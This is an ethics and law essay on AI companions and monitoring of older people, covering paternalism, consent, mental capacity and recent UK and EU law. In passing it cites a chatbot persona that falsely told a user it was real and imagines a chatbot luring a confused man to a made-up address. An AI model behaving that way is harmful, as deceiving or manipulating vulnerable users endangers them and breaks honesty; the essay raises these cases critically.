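The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Mill supports it by saying that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about their own wellbeing than others do. He allows an exception to the second claim for people with a strong personal attachment, which would include most daughters. The first claim is stronger. The adult children whom Berridge and Wetle interviewed cared about their mothers but were poor at predicting how their mothers would react to monitoring.

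Dworkin objects that the fourth step is a factual claim with obvious exceptions, so it can support a presumption against paternalism but not a ban. He finds a second argument in Mill that does not depend on results. Being able to choose is valuable in itself, and a way of living suits someone partly "because it is his own mode". On this view, telling the daughter could wrong the mother even if the mother benefited.

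### Soft and hard paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Dworkin later proposed calling an act paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and solely for their own good.

If the companion tells the daughter about the fall, it clearly does so without the mother's consent. The mother loses control over who knows, and her daughter may start making decisions for her, even though nobody has stopped her from doing anything. It is less certain that the third condition, acting for the mother's good, is met. A company might send the alert to avoid a lawsuit, or because the daughter pays the subscription. In that case it is not acting paternalistically, but it also can't defend itself by appealing to the mother's good.

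In *Legal Paternalism*, Joel Feinberg drew a distinction that philosophers still use. He concluded that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to step in temporarily to find out whether it is (quoted in Arneson, 1980, *Mill versus Paternalism*). This is soft paternalism, which means interfering only when a choice may not be informed, voluntary or competent. Hard paternalism means overriding an informed, voluntary and competent choice for the person's own good. If a man about to cross an unsafe bridge speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger, a soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear that he understood and then let him cross, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

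The woman may have hit her head and be confused. She may not know that older people who hit their heads should see a doctor right away, or she may wrongly believe that her daughter would make her move into a care home. Soft paternalism allows the companion to ask about her head, check that she is making sense and correct any mistaken beliefs. If she answers sensibly and still doesn't want her daughter told, the companion has to respect her decision under this view. Even if she seems confused, a nurse might be a better person to tell than her daughter.

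A hard paternalist could still tell the daughter about the fall, on the grounds that she would take up the rug and prevent a worse one. Pope quotes the medical ethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who defend this view, arguing that concern for a person's good sometimes justifies restricting even autonomous actions.

In practice the two can be hard to distinguish. *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a set of lecture notes, lists what makes a choice non-voluntary for Feinberg: misinformation, neurosis, clouded judgement, or a risk so unreasonable that one can presume the person is not choosing freely. That presumption makes sense for the notes' example, someone about to saw off her own arm, but a worried relative could extend it to treat any refusal of help as proof of confusion. The woman's choice is not unreasonable in that way, since most falls do no lasting damage and keeping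 quiet spares her an argument.

*Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg's rule concerns criminal law. A message to a daughter is much milder than a prison sentence, so someone could accept the rule for the state and allow families more latitude. But relatives can interfere in matters where no court would, such as whether a lonely woman opens her front door to see who is passing.

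Dworkin would allow more paternalism than Feinberg. His example is the seat belt, which barely inconveniences the driver and greatly reduces the risk of serious injury. He thinks rational people, knowing how badly they judge remote dangers, would agree in advance to some restrictions of this kind, as a sort of insurance. An alert to a daughter might be like a seat belt for her mother if the daughter would respond by buying a non-slip mat. If she would start looking at care homes instead, the mother could lose something she values more than safety.

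He also proposes two limits on paternalistic laws. The authorities must carry a heavy burden of proof, and they must choose the least restrictive alternative even when it is expensive or inconvenient. Telling the daughter about a minor fall meets neither condition at present. No trial has shown that passing on such news against a person's wishes protects them, and the companion could first encourage the woman to see her doctor or ask a neighbour to move the rug.

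### The dignity of risk

Much writing on elder care uses the phrase "dignity of risk", which comes from the field of intellectual disability. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, Perske (1972) described a study tour of services in Denmark and Sweden for people with intellectual disabilities. He ran an association for such people in Omaha and thought American services protected them from nearly everything.

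In Stockholm, young people had to find their own way to a club in the city centre before they could become full members. In Örebro, a man of 19 with Down's syndrome operated a large punch press, and deaf men with intellectual disabilities worked at heavy lathes. Their foreman pointed out that a hearing worker can tell by the sound when a machine is about to break. These men couldn't, so he taught them to watch for it.

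Perske argues for letting people face ordinary dangers because they develop by doing so, and because removing every danger lowers them in their own eyes and in other people's. *Robots and human dignity* (2014) notes that some writers distinguish the dignity every human being has from kinds that come in degrees. Perske is mainly concerned with the second sort, which overprotection can take away.

*Dignity of Risk* (2011), a post on a healthcare ethics blog, applies the idea to a frail 84-year-old woman who lives alone, loves her apartment and may fall. The argument from development is weaker for her, because she has been running her own life for decades, but the argument from respect still applies well. If the woman's daughter gets a message every time her mother stumbles, both may begin to think of the mother as someone who can't be left alone.

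Perske's argument has limits that people who borrow the phrase "dignity of risk" can easily miss. He defended a "fair and prudent" share of risk, suited to what each person could do, rather than any risk a person chose. He also gave no injury figures, so we can't tell from his account how safe the Swedish workshops were. And the foreman in Örebro did not simply leave his men to manage the risks themselves. The equivalent for an older woman might be a physiotherapist who teaches her to get up off the floor, which would make her safer without anyone watching her.

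### Robots as false friends

Sparrow and Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006) argues that it is unethical to give older people robots for companionship. A robot can't care about anyone, so someone who feels that it cares for her must be mistaken. Most people want to have friends, not merely to believe they have them, which is why few would swap their lives for a perfect simulation of a better one. The paper concludes that a robot that makes its owner happy by deceiving her does her no real good, and that whoever gives it to her is manipulating her.

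Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, think this is too simple. People can enjoy treating a machine as if it were alive while knowing that it isn't, much as they enjoy a play. Some benefits don't depend on any belief about the robot. In one study they cite, care home residents talked to each other more after a robot seal called Paro arrived. In another, an 84-year-old man talked much more to his children once he had a robot dog to show them.

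The reply works well for Anthony Niemiec, the ElliQ owner who says it is "like" having somebody living with him. It does not help with Wongbandue, who asked whether Billie was real and got a false answer. It also leaves out deception about privacy, which matters more for monitoring. A woman may happily pretend that her doll loves her without agreeing to pretend that their conversations are private. If the doll behaves like a confidante and sends what she says to a welfare worker, she may be wrong about where her words go even if she knows it is a machine. The Sharkeys come close to this point when they warn that people may welcome a friendly-looking robot into places where they would not accept a surveillance camera.

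The Sparrows' other main argument is that robots will replace people. Some frail people regularly talk to few people besides their cleaner, so even a robot vacuum cleaner could leave them lonelier. The Sparrows think managers will use robots to cut staff, because staffing makes up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. Many robotics researchers hope instead that their machines will give staff more time to talk. The Sparrows expect monitoring to affect families similarly, with remote checks replacing visits and trust.

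There is still little evidence for the prediction that relatives will visit less once a companion is installed. One son in the ATTILA households did visit less after his father got a fall detector. But Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, point out that video calls can bring in relatives who live too far away to visit. Both effects probably occur. A service that installs companions could check by counting visits before and after, though few seem to have tried.

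Some of the Sparrows' case is out of date. They wrote that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, but Niemiec has had his for about four years. Robert Sparrow's later paper *Robots in aged care* accepts that pessimism about what robots can do may turn out to be wrong. The Sparrows' proposed test, which has lasted better, is to ask a representative group of older people, after a proper discussion with experts on both sides, whether they want robots in these roles. The choice should include realistic alternatives, such as fewer hours of human care, and not just a robot or nothing.

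### A robot that stops its user

The Sharkeys worry more about privacy and liberty. Someone might steer a robot round an older woman's flat before she is dressed, so they suggest that the robot should have to do the equivalent of knocking. A robot could also record everything that happens for the rest of her life. If she is too confused to agree, they doubt that her children should be able to give up her privacy on her behalf.

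"Granny and the robots" (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) starts its discussion of liberty with a robot that turns off a cooker someone has left on. The robot might also gently restrain a woman who is climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, or take fattening food away from her. Stopping someone from walking into heavy traffic seems plainly right, but it depends on trusting the robot to recognise danger, and the paper warns of a slide towards "authoritarian robotics".

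A slide into paternalism is not inevitable, and the Sharkeys describe a smart home that stopped at a good point. Engineers built it for a man with dementia, in consultation with his daughter and care workers. It turned off the taps or the cooker if he left them on, but he could turn them back on. If he went to the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and it alerted staff in the building only if he went out anyway. He slept better afterwards. This is one case, but it shows that a system can interrupt someone without taking the decision away from him.

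An AI companion without arms can't physically hold anyone back, but it can lead other people to restrain someone. William Anansi's daughter, for example, had him traced to the market and told him to come home. The message itself didn't restrict him, so a company could truthfully say that its product had never stopped anybody from going out.

### Autonomy before safety

Sorell and Draper, whose framework informed the focus groups about Louis and his falls, offer a more definite rule. They list six values for a home robot: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They define autonomy as choosing one's own goals and how to pursue them, and independence as being able to carry out those choices without other people's permission or help. An older woman who needs someone to do her shopping has lost some independence, but she can still decide what to eat.

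One argument against paternalism is that autonomy should normally take priority when it conflicts with other values. Older people are adults, and since a forgetful or immobile person of 40 may run her own life, a mentally able person of 80 should be allowed to do the same. If she would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, that is up to her, and she should be able to switch off the robot's reminders about the frame. She may even decide what counts as an emergency. For example, a flood sensor could cut off the water and then ask her, rather than an outsider, what to do next.

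Sorell and Draper answer the objection that safety must come first, because a dead person has no autonomy, by arguing that most dangers are less serious than death. They accept limits where the harm would be major. For example, a robot should refuse a request to drop its user off a balcony, partly because it could not tell whether the user was competent to make that request. They also accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90. But they want the threshold for overriding someone to stay high, because otherwise age alone would gradually remove every choice.

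Sorell and Draper argue that robots should not normally report on their users without permission, but that there "may be occasions" when a robot should report a fall against the user's wishes. They do not say which occasions, but their reasoning suggests that a robot should not report the fall of the woman who got up after a minute, and that perhaps it should if someone has broken a hip.

Critics also object that the framework ignores carers. Louis's daughters-in-law had to care for him after a bad fall, so his choice didn't affect only him. Perhaps people should have less freedom to take risks the more they depend on others. Sorell and Draper answer that their robot is for people with only moderate disabilities, so the hard trade-offs don't arise, and that carers who want a veto must justify it.

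That answer leaves out many of the people most likely to have a monitor. A better one would be that a daughter is entitled to decide how much care she will give, and to say so ("If you break your hip, I can't move in with you"), but that this doesn't entitle her to a report on her mother's every stumble. She needs some idea of how her mother is managing in order to plan, but she can ask, and if her mother won't tell her, she can plan with that in mind.

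### Choices made with other people

Some philosophers think this whole debate treats people as too separate from each other. Their view, called relational autonomy, is that people form their values and make their choices with and through others, and can lose the ability to choose well if those relationships go wrong. For example, the woman's wish to hide her fall makes sense only in light of her relationship with her daughter, and it may come from a habit of sparing her children that she learned over a lifetime.

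Families could use this idea to argue for access. They could say that if the mother's choices are partly a family matter, the family should have the facts, and that her wish not to be a burden might not be fully her own. But family ties influence nearly everything that parents and children decide about each other. If that influence were enough to set a wish aside, the mother's willingness to accept monitoring for her daughter's peace of mind would be just as suspect as her refusal.

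Relational autonomy supports involving the family more than it supports giving them access. If the daughter explains why she worries and the mother explains why she keeps quiet, the conversation might change what either of them wants. If the companion secretly alerts the daughter instead, they don't have that conversation, and the mother is left to discover later that the companion has been reporting on her. Some families prefer to make such decisions together, and a mother in one of them may want her daughter to hear about every fall. If she says so, the companion can report with her agreement.

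Although they don't use the term, the Sparrows argue that part of exercising autonomy is having another person take one's wishes seriously, and that a machine's obedience can't provide this. If they are right, a companion that keeps the fall private gives the woman only part of what she needs. It would mean more to her if her daughter knew and accepted that the companion did not report minor falls.

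### Whether being watched buys more years at home

The most persuasive argument for monitoring does not put safety above freedom at all. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The woman wants to stay in her own home more than she wants to avoid being watched.
2. An accident or illness that nobody notices in time is likely to force her out.
3. Monitoring would catch enough of these to keep her at home longer.
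4. So monitoring gives her more of what she herself wants.

Dworkin would have some sympathy with this, since he takes from Mill the principle that paternalism can be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person. Mill would not enforce a contract to become a slave, for example, because it gives up all later choices. Hiding a fall is much less final, because the woman can tell her daughter next week if she changes her mind.

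The third step is an empirical claim, and trials have not confirmed it so far. ATTILA found no clear delay in moves into care. Companies that sell monitoring as a way to stay independent are promising a benefit that nobody has yet shown.

Even if a better trial found that monitoring added five months to an average of two years at home, the argument would still need its first step, which is about this particular woman. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes choices that are mistaken by the person's own standards from those that are mistaken only by someone else's. A woman who wants above all to stay at home, but ignores dizzy spells that a doctor could treat, may be mistaken by her own standards, and somebody should tell her so. Another woman might understand the figures and prefer 24 months at home unmonitored to 29 months monitored. The argument gives no reason to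 override her, because she has made no mistake that monitoring could correct.

The extra months may also be worth less than they seem. Feinberg warned that adults treated as children come to be like children. If a woman stops opening her door, going out at night or inviting a male friend round because her son will see it on his phone, she still lives at home, but with less of the freedom that made her want to stay there.

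### The hours on the floor

The case against monitoring also has a weakness, since an older woman who accepts the risk of living alone unwatched may have accepted a different risk from the one she faces. The case rests on the premise that a competent adult is entitled to take risks with her own life, so others should leave her alone if she knows the risk and accepts it. But people who say they would rather fall than be watched may be thinking of a bruise, or perhaps a quick death, and not of a night on a cold floor, unable to reach a phone.

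Fleming and Brayne found that very old people who fall often lie on the floor for a long time, unable to get up, even when they own an alarm. A long wait can turn a minor fall into a serious illness, and someone who was managing alone may no longer be able to. It is hard to tell how often the wait itself causes the harm, because people who can't get up are usually frailer to begin with. But people who refuse monitoring in order to stay independent should know that a long wait after a fall could cost them their independence.

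If she is unaware of the risks, a warning is enough. If she understands all this and still refuses a monitor, soft paternalism gives nobody the right to install one. But if she already has a companion and lies on the floor without answering it, she is no longer making a choice for others to respect. "Don't tell my daughter", said after a fall she got up from, does not mean "Leave me here". Calling for help is then much like seizing the man at the bridge, and it can be done without involving her daughter or disclosing anything she has said in private.

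The hardest case is someone who can't get up but can talk, and who says she will manage, as one person in Fleming and Brayne's study eventually did. Dworkin's discussion of Odysseus suggests a solution. Odysseus told his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to untie him, because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. Similarly, a woman could tell her companion in advance to call for help if she had been on the floor for half an hour, whatever she said at the time. This would not be paternalism in the usual sense, because she would be overruling herself.

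Such an instruction should not bind her permanently. Mill thought people were poor judges of what would suit them in the distant future, and he distrusted decisions they could not reverse if experience showed them to be mistaken. So she should be able to change the instruction on any ordinary day, but not while she is on the floor after a fall. Advance directives, which people write in case they lose capacity, raise a harder version of the same problem, because people who lose capacity may never be able to reconsider them.

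## Consent, mental capacity and the law

A woman who tells her AI companion in advance when to call for help has given unusually good consent, because she has pictured a particular situation and chosen what should happen in it. Most consent to monitoring is much vaguer. People sign a form on the day someone installs the device, and relatives, councils and companies then rely on that signature for years.

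### What a user would have to know

European data protection law, which has applied since 2018 and which Britain still largely follows, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The user of a companion that listens all day would therefore have to know what the microphone picks up when she isn't talking to it, what the software works out from the sound, who receives the results, and how to stop the reports. She doesn't need to know how speech recognition works. If she can correctly say "it rings my daughter if I fall, but it doesn't tell her what I say", she has understood the main point.

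Older people often agree to monitoring partly to please their families. The 79-year-old man who complained about his sensors but kept them to reassure his relatives may still have given valid consent, since their peace of mind is a respectable reason. It would be different if he had felt unable to refuse. English judges made this distinction in *Re T* (1992), about a pregnant woman who refused a blood transfusion after time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. Lord Donaldson accepted that relatives may persuade a patient, even strongly, but a refusal does not count if they have overborne her will and she is speaking only "for a quiet life". With monitoring, a nurse could ask the person alone whether they want it, and ask again a few weeks later, when refusing would no longer disappoint someone who has just delivered the equipment.

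Consent also goes out of date as software changes. A pendant bought in 2016 still does what it did then, but an update could let a companion look for signs of dementia in the pauses in its user's speech, and the company could run the new software on years of old recordings. It would be better to ask for consent only when the companion is about to infer something new or share information with someone new, and to leave the function off until the user agrees. If users were asked at every update, they would soon say yes without listening.

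### From safety to diagnosis

People may accept a device for safety and later find that it can diagnose them. *Smart sensors could flag stroke risk in older people living alone*, an NR Times news report (July 2026), describes a South Korean study of 1,224 people aged 65 or over who lived alone. The researchers collected 14 days of data from motion, door, temperature and humidity sensors and trained AI models to find patterns linked to disease of the brain's blood vessels. Signs of early disease included moving about for longer before bed and falling asleep later. In a test on past data, one model identified 95% of the cases in which a stroke diagnosis followed within four weeks, and correctly ruled out 97% of the others.

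Those figures look better than they would in a real service. Together with the published accuracy of 96.5%, they imply that about a quarter of the test cases came from people about to get a diagnosis, a far larger share than in ordinary life. If 1% of people have a stroke each year, a service monitoring 10,000 people would see about eight strokes in four weeks. At the published rates, it would predict nearly all eight but also give false warnings to about 300 other people.

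The study participants may well have agreed to have their sensors estimate their risk of a stroke, but a woman who accepted the same kind of sensors from her council to detect a fall or a missed meal has not. The service would have to ask her, because although she might be glad of the warning, she might also prefer not to live with a frightening prediction that is usually wrong, or worry about what an insurer would do with it.

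Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, treats health information that a company infers from other data as health data. A company needs consent to collect this information for a stated purpose, and separate consent to share it, unless the collection or sharing is necessary for a service the customer has requested. That exception is a weakness, because a company could avoid asking for consent by describing its companion as a health monitor from the start.

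Relatives can change the purpose of monitoring too. *Considering 'deprivation of liberty' in a family home setting after AGNI* (Kitzinger, 2026) describes a June hearing in the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people in England and Wales who lack capacity. The parents of a woman in her twenties with a severe learning disability and epilepsy had put cameras in her annex. Her lawyer said they first justified the lounge camera as a check on incidents with staff, such as unexplained bruises, but later wanted it for training staff and showing her seizures to clinicians. The judge approved the camera because ordinary carers often couldn't recognise the seizures. Although the new purpose was a good one, the woman could not agree to it herself, so someone had to reconsider the camera.

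### Visitors, carers and the dead

The cameras in that annex also filmed the staff. One recorded a night worker asleep, and both night workers had received final written warnings for sleeping on duty. Parents have good reason to want to know this. But a home-care worker may visit several monitored homes in a day, and can hardly refuse to be recorded without losing the work. A friend can avoid being recorded by staying away, but then the older person loses the visit.

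Washington State's 1967 recording law protects visitors more than most such laws. It requires the consent of everyone in a private conversation before anyone records or transmits it. One participant can obtain that consent by announcing the recording, as long as the announcement is also recorded. The law makes exceptions, such as for reporting a medical emergency. A woman in Seattle with an always-on companion would therefore have to tell her friend about it each time they sat down to talk. Blum's father, who lives with a listening device, would have to warn his guests if he lived in Washington.

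The law on recording conversations does not cover coughs, footsteps or silent video. It also does little to limit what a company does with speech once everyone has agreed to the recording. European data protection law covers more kinds of data but exempts purely personal or household activity. A son who listens to his father on his phone may therefore be exempt, but the company that processes the sound for him is not.

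An AI companion's recordings may still exist after its user dies. Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is working with older people to study what should happen to a companion robot's data when its owner dies. "We don't know the answers," she says in Sweatman (2026), *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*. European data protection law does not cover dead people's data, though individual countries can make their own rules. Most American states have a law that lets people specify, in a will or an online setting, whether an executor may read their electronic messages. Its drafters had email in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers conversations with an AI companion.

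After a user dies, her family might want the companion's recordings as a keepsake, or as evidence if they suspect that a carer neglected her. But the recordings may also include things she said about her family. The simplest solution is for the companion's maker to ask her at the start whether to delete everything when she dies or pass it to a named person, and to delete it if she never answers. Even if she chooses to pass the recordings on, any living friends whose voices are in them still have rights over them in Europe.

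### Capacity for one decision at one time

Consent requires mental capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision only if, when it needs to be made, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain means they cannot understand the relevant information, cannot retain it, cannot weigh it or cannot communicate a choice. Others must presume that an adult has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't.

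An older woman may have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. To decide whether her daughter should hear about this evening's fall, she needs only a few facts, most of which she already knows. Deciding whether to live with a microphone for five years is harder. She may also be clear in the morning and muddled by dusk, as some people with dementia are. A score that an AI companion calculated from her speech last month can't show whether she has capacity today, though it might be a reason for someone to check.

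The Act also forbids treating people as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. If the 84-year-old who tripped on her rug understands that she may fall again and still does not want her daughter involved, she has the capacity to make that decision, even if her daughter would think it foolish.

If someone lacks capacity for a decision, whoever makes it must act in that person's best interests, which need not mean choosing the safest option. In a 2007 case about a vulnerable woman's relationship with her partner, the judge James Munby asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and consult the people who care for them where practicable.

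They must also consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. This usually counts against a companion that records speech if a fall detector would do, but it sometimes favours a machine over human carers. In the hearing that Kitzinger observed, the judge accepted a camera above the woman's bed because the alternative was for carers to sit in her bedroom and stare at her.

A single protective setting for everyone with dementia would fit badly with this approach. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used AI systems for health questions, mental exercise and company. Restrictions on the AI and oversight by carers supported people with severe impairment but could limit the autonomy of those with mild impairment. As impairment got worse, people became less able to notice or resist the limits, so conflict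 over them became less visible. Relatives and doctors spoke for all 11 people with severe impairment, so the finding that the limits suited this group partly reflects carers' views.

The Mental Capacity Act gives much less protection to people who have capacity but little choice, such as a lonely user who must accept a company's terms or lose her AI companion.

### Supported decision-making

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that oversees the convention went further, saying that countries should stop letting others decide in a person's best interests. If nobody can establish what the person wants, it said, decisions should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences.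 The committee's opinion is not binding, and many governments, including Britain's, have kept best-interests decisions. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

The approaches differ less in practice than this suggests, since the English Act also requires helping people make decisions and considering their wishes. They differ most when someone wants something that others think is bad for her. Under the Act, whoever makes a best-interests decision can go against her wishes after weighing them, while the committee's approach is to work out what she wants and help her get it.

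Critics object that some people with advanced dementia have no settled will to interpret, so a relative will end up deciding and presenting the decision as the person's own. Support can also turn into pressure, since the daughter who explains the companion to her mother may be the one who wants it installed. Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. A companion could do some of the explaining, because it can repeat an answer as often as needed. But its maker profits when the user agrees, so someone independent should check what the user has understood.

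### Earlier wishes and present ones

Philosophers disagree about what to do when someone with dementia no longer wants what she once asked for. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for honouring the earlier wish. He distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and pleasure, from critical interests in having a life that goes well by one's own standards. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin thought that if Margo had signed a document while well refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, doctors should respect it, because she was able to judge her life as a whole when she signed it and had since lost that ability.

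In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied that people who sign such documents usually know little about life with dementia and can't revise them later if it turns out better than they feared. Many people, she added, take life as it comes rather than planning it as a whole. She argued that letting Margo die for the sake of a plan she no longer has would sacrifice the interests she has now.

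In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that both of them underestimate people like Margo. Many people in the early and middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values an activity thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or feels ashamed when he does it badly. A person with Alzheimer's may need help to act on a value because he can no longer work out the steps, but he still holds that value and isn't just remembering it.

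Suppose a man of 76 agrees in writing to have an AI companion that alerts his son if he falls. Four years later he has moderate dementia and unplugs it most evenings.

For Ronald Dworkin, much would depend on why the man had agreed. If he wanted above all to end his days at home and thought the companion would help, his son has a reason to plug it back in. If he agreed because the installer was pleasant, his signature is weak evidence of what mattered to him. Dresser would look at how the device affects him now. If its voice frightens him at night, it should go, whatever he once signed. Jaworska's approach requires someone to listen to his reasons. If he complains that the light keeps him awake, a piece of tape over it can solve the problem. If he says he won't have people listening to him in his own house, he is expressing a value, which deserves respect even if he can't say who would be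 listening.

In most such cases the present objection should take priority. Margo's case is about life and death, whereas this man will probably come to no harm tonight, and his son can raise the matter again tomorrow. The monitoring annoys him every evening, and its benefit is uncertain. If he is in serious danger and his earlier reason was strong, the family could try something that bothers him less, such as a silent sensor. Plugging the companion back in after he falls asleep would deceive him about what is in his bedroom.

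In English law, the Mental Capacity Act makes advance refusals binding only for medical treatment. If an older man loses capacity, his earlier decision to accept or refuse a companion is therefore not binding, but whoever decides for him must take into account any written statement he made about it, along with what he seems to want now. While he still has capacity, he can appoint an attorney to make welfare decisions for him later, and he need not choose a son who wants to receive the companion's alerts.

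### Let's Talk Tech

A written statement is more useful if it gives reasons and conditions. Clara Berridge, who led the study of mothers and their adult children, has developed a web application, Let's Talk Tech, to help people write one. A person with mild Alzheimer's disease and the relative or friend who supports them go through four modules together, on location tracking, indoor sensors, web cameras and AI companion robots (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022, *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*).

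Each module explains what the device does and its main risks and benefits, and prompts the pair to discuss how they feel about it. The person with Alzheimer's then records whether they would want the device, refuse it or accept it on certain conditions. The application also offers alternatives, so that someone who refuses a camera can still choose another form of help. At the end it produces a summary that the pair can change later. Its general questions cover options that could reduce the risks of monitoring. In an earlier survey of 825 people, 201 of them with memory problems or concerns, respondents considered such options very important.

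*Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) describes the first test of the application. Thirty-three pairs enrolled, each made up of a person with Alzheimer's and a care partner, and 29 finished. More than 90% of participants thought the application was balanced and about the right length. After using it, both members of the pair felt they understood the devices better, and the care partners felt more prepared to make decisions. The gains were generally larger for the care partners. *Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reports that care partners' understanding improved for all four kinds of device, while the understanding of people with Alzheimer's improved for only two. Care partners also knew more about what the other person wanted, which may matter most later on.

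The test had no comparison group, and people's ratings of their understanding can rise after any friendly explanation. All the pairs lived together and all but one were couples, whereas the disagreements in Berridge's earlier study were between parents who lived alone and their children. Nobody has yet followed the pairs long enough to see whether families act on the summaries.

Relatives and clinicians can follow the technology preferences a person with dementia has recorded only if they can find them. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked 32 clinicians and 15 pairs, each made up of a person with dementia and a care partner, about sharing summaries of these preferences. Ten of the care partners wanted to share the summaries with other relatives, and about half wanted to share them with clinicians. Thirty of the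 clinicians wanted to see their patients' summaries, and most of those thirty wanted them in the electronic health record. An AI companion could also store the summary and read it back when its user seems to have changed her mind.

### Supervision, liberty and the 2026 ruling

The most important recent legal change for people in Britain who lack capacity concerns when their care counts as a deprivation of liberty. Under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, nobody may be deprived of their liberty without a lawful procedure and a way to challenge it. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that people who lack capacity to agree to their living arrangements are deprived of their liberty if they are under "continuous supervision and control" and not free to leave. The ruling applied even if they were happy, or lived with a foster family rather than on a locked ward.

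That test could cover fairly ordinary monitoring. For example, a woman with dementia might have had council carers in her own flat, an AI companion that listened day and night, and a door sensor that alerted someone to lead her back inside. If she lacked the capacity to agree to this, she was probably deprived of her liberty even if she liked it, and the council needed a court's permission.

On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). According to the press summary, courts must now consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects. People who lack capacity can also give "valid consent" to confinement if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to know and communicate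 whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

The woman in the flat is now unlikely to count as deprived of her liberty. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), an analysis by barristers, notes that restrictions on someone in her own home would have to be more severe to count, such as restraint, medication and seclusion together. Being content still does not count as consent to the companion under the Mental Capacity Act. Whoever installs it must act in her best interests, and any restriction must be necessary and proportionate. But she loses an outside check, because fewer people will now have a representative, an independent assessment of their best interests or legal aid regardless of their means.

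A practical argument for a narrower test was that requests to authorise deprivations of liberty had reached 365,000 a year, against an original official estimate of 21,000. But three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports.

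Much now depends on how well officials can tell whether someone is content. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns that compliance is not automatically consent. It tells assessors to look for sedation, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and a wish not to be a burden. The last of these is also a common reason older people accept monitoring. A companion also makes contentment harder to judge. If a doll cheers its user up every morning, her good mood may show that she likes the doll rather than that she accepts being watched.

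Lower courts have begun to apply the ruling, though most of their decisions depend on the facts of the case and do not bind other courts, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post- AGNI case tracker* (2026). Judges have given a lot of weight to objections. In a case covered by Open Justice Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026), the judge found that a woman was objecting as loudly and as often as her condition allowed, and held that she was exactly the kind of person the safeguards are for. Another judge, quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026), placed the cases on a spectrum from a young person happy in a foster home to a teenager who strongly objected to a secure unit. In the middle were people who objected only now and then, or who neither clearly objected nor clearly agreed.

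Monitoring equipment can still count as a restriction. The law firm Anthony Collins describes a supported-living case in which a judge concluded that a deprivation of liberty was very likely, partly because of door sensors, locked doors and window restrictors. The law may change again soon, since one of the new cases is going straight to the Court of Appeal (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026).

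Article 5 protects physical liberty, so it offers little protection against a microphone, which doesn't stop anyone from going out. It also requires some involvement by the state, which may be absent if a son buys the device himself. Article 8, the right to private life, fits monitoring better. In the case Kitzinger observed, the judge decided, with apparent reluctance, that the young woman was not deprived of her liberty, but he found that her care and the cameras interfered hugely with her privacy. He thought the interference was justified but wanted someone to keep reviewing it.

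### Laws aimed at AI

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies if distortion is either the objective or the effect, so it does not require intent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that persuaded a confused old man to travel at night to a made-up address might well fall under the ban.

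The ban would be harder to use against a companion that makes its user feel guilty for going out, because someone would have to prove significant harm. It also does not cover a companion that quietly reports to relatives without changing how its user behaves. A separate ban on inferring emotions from voices or faces applies at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not apply to someone at home. A visiting carer might rely on it, since the older person's living room is her workplace.

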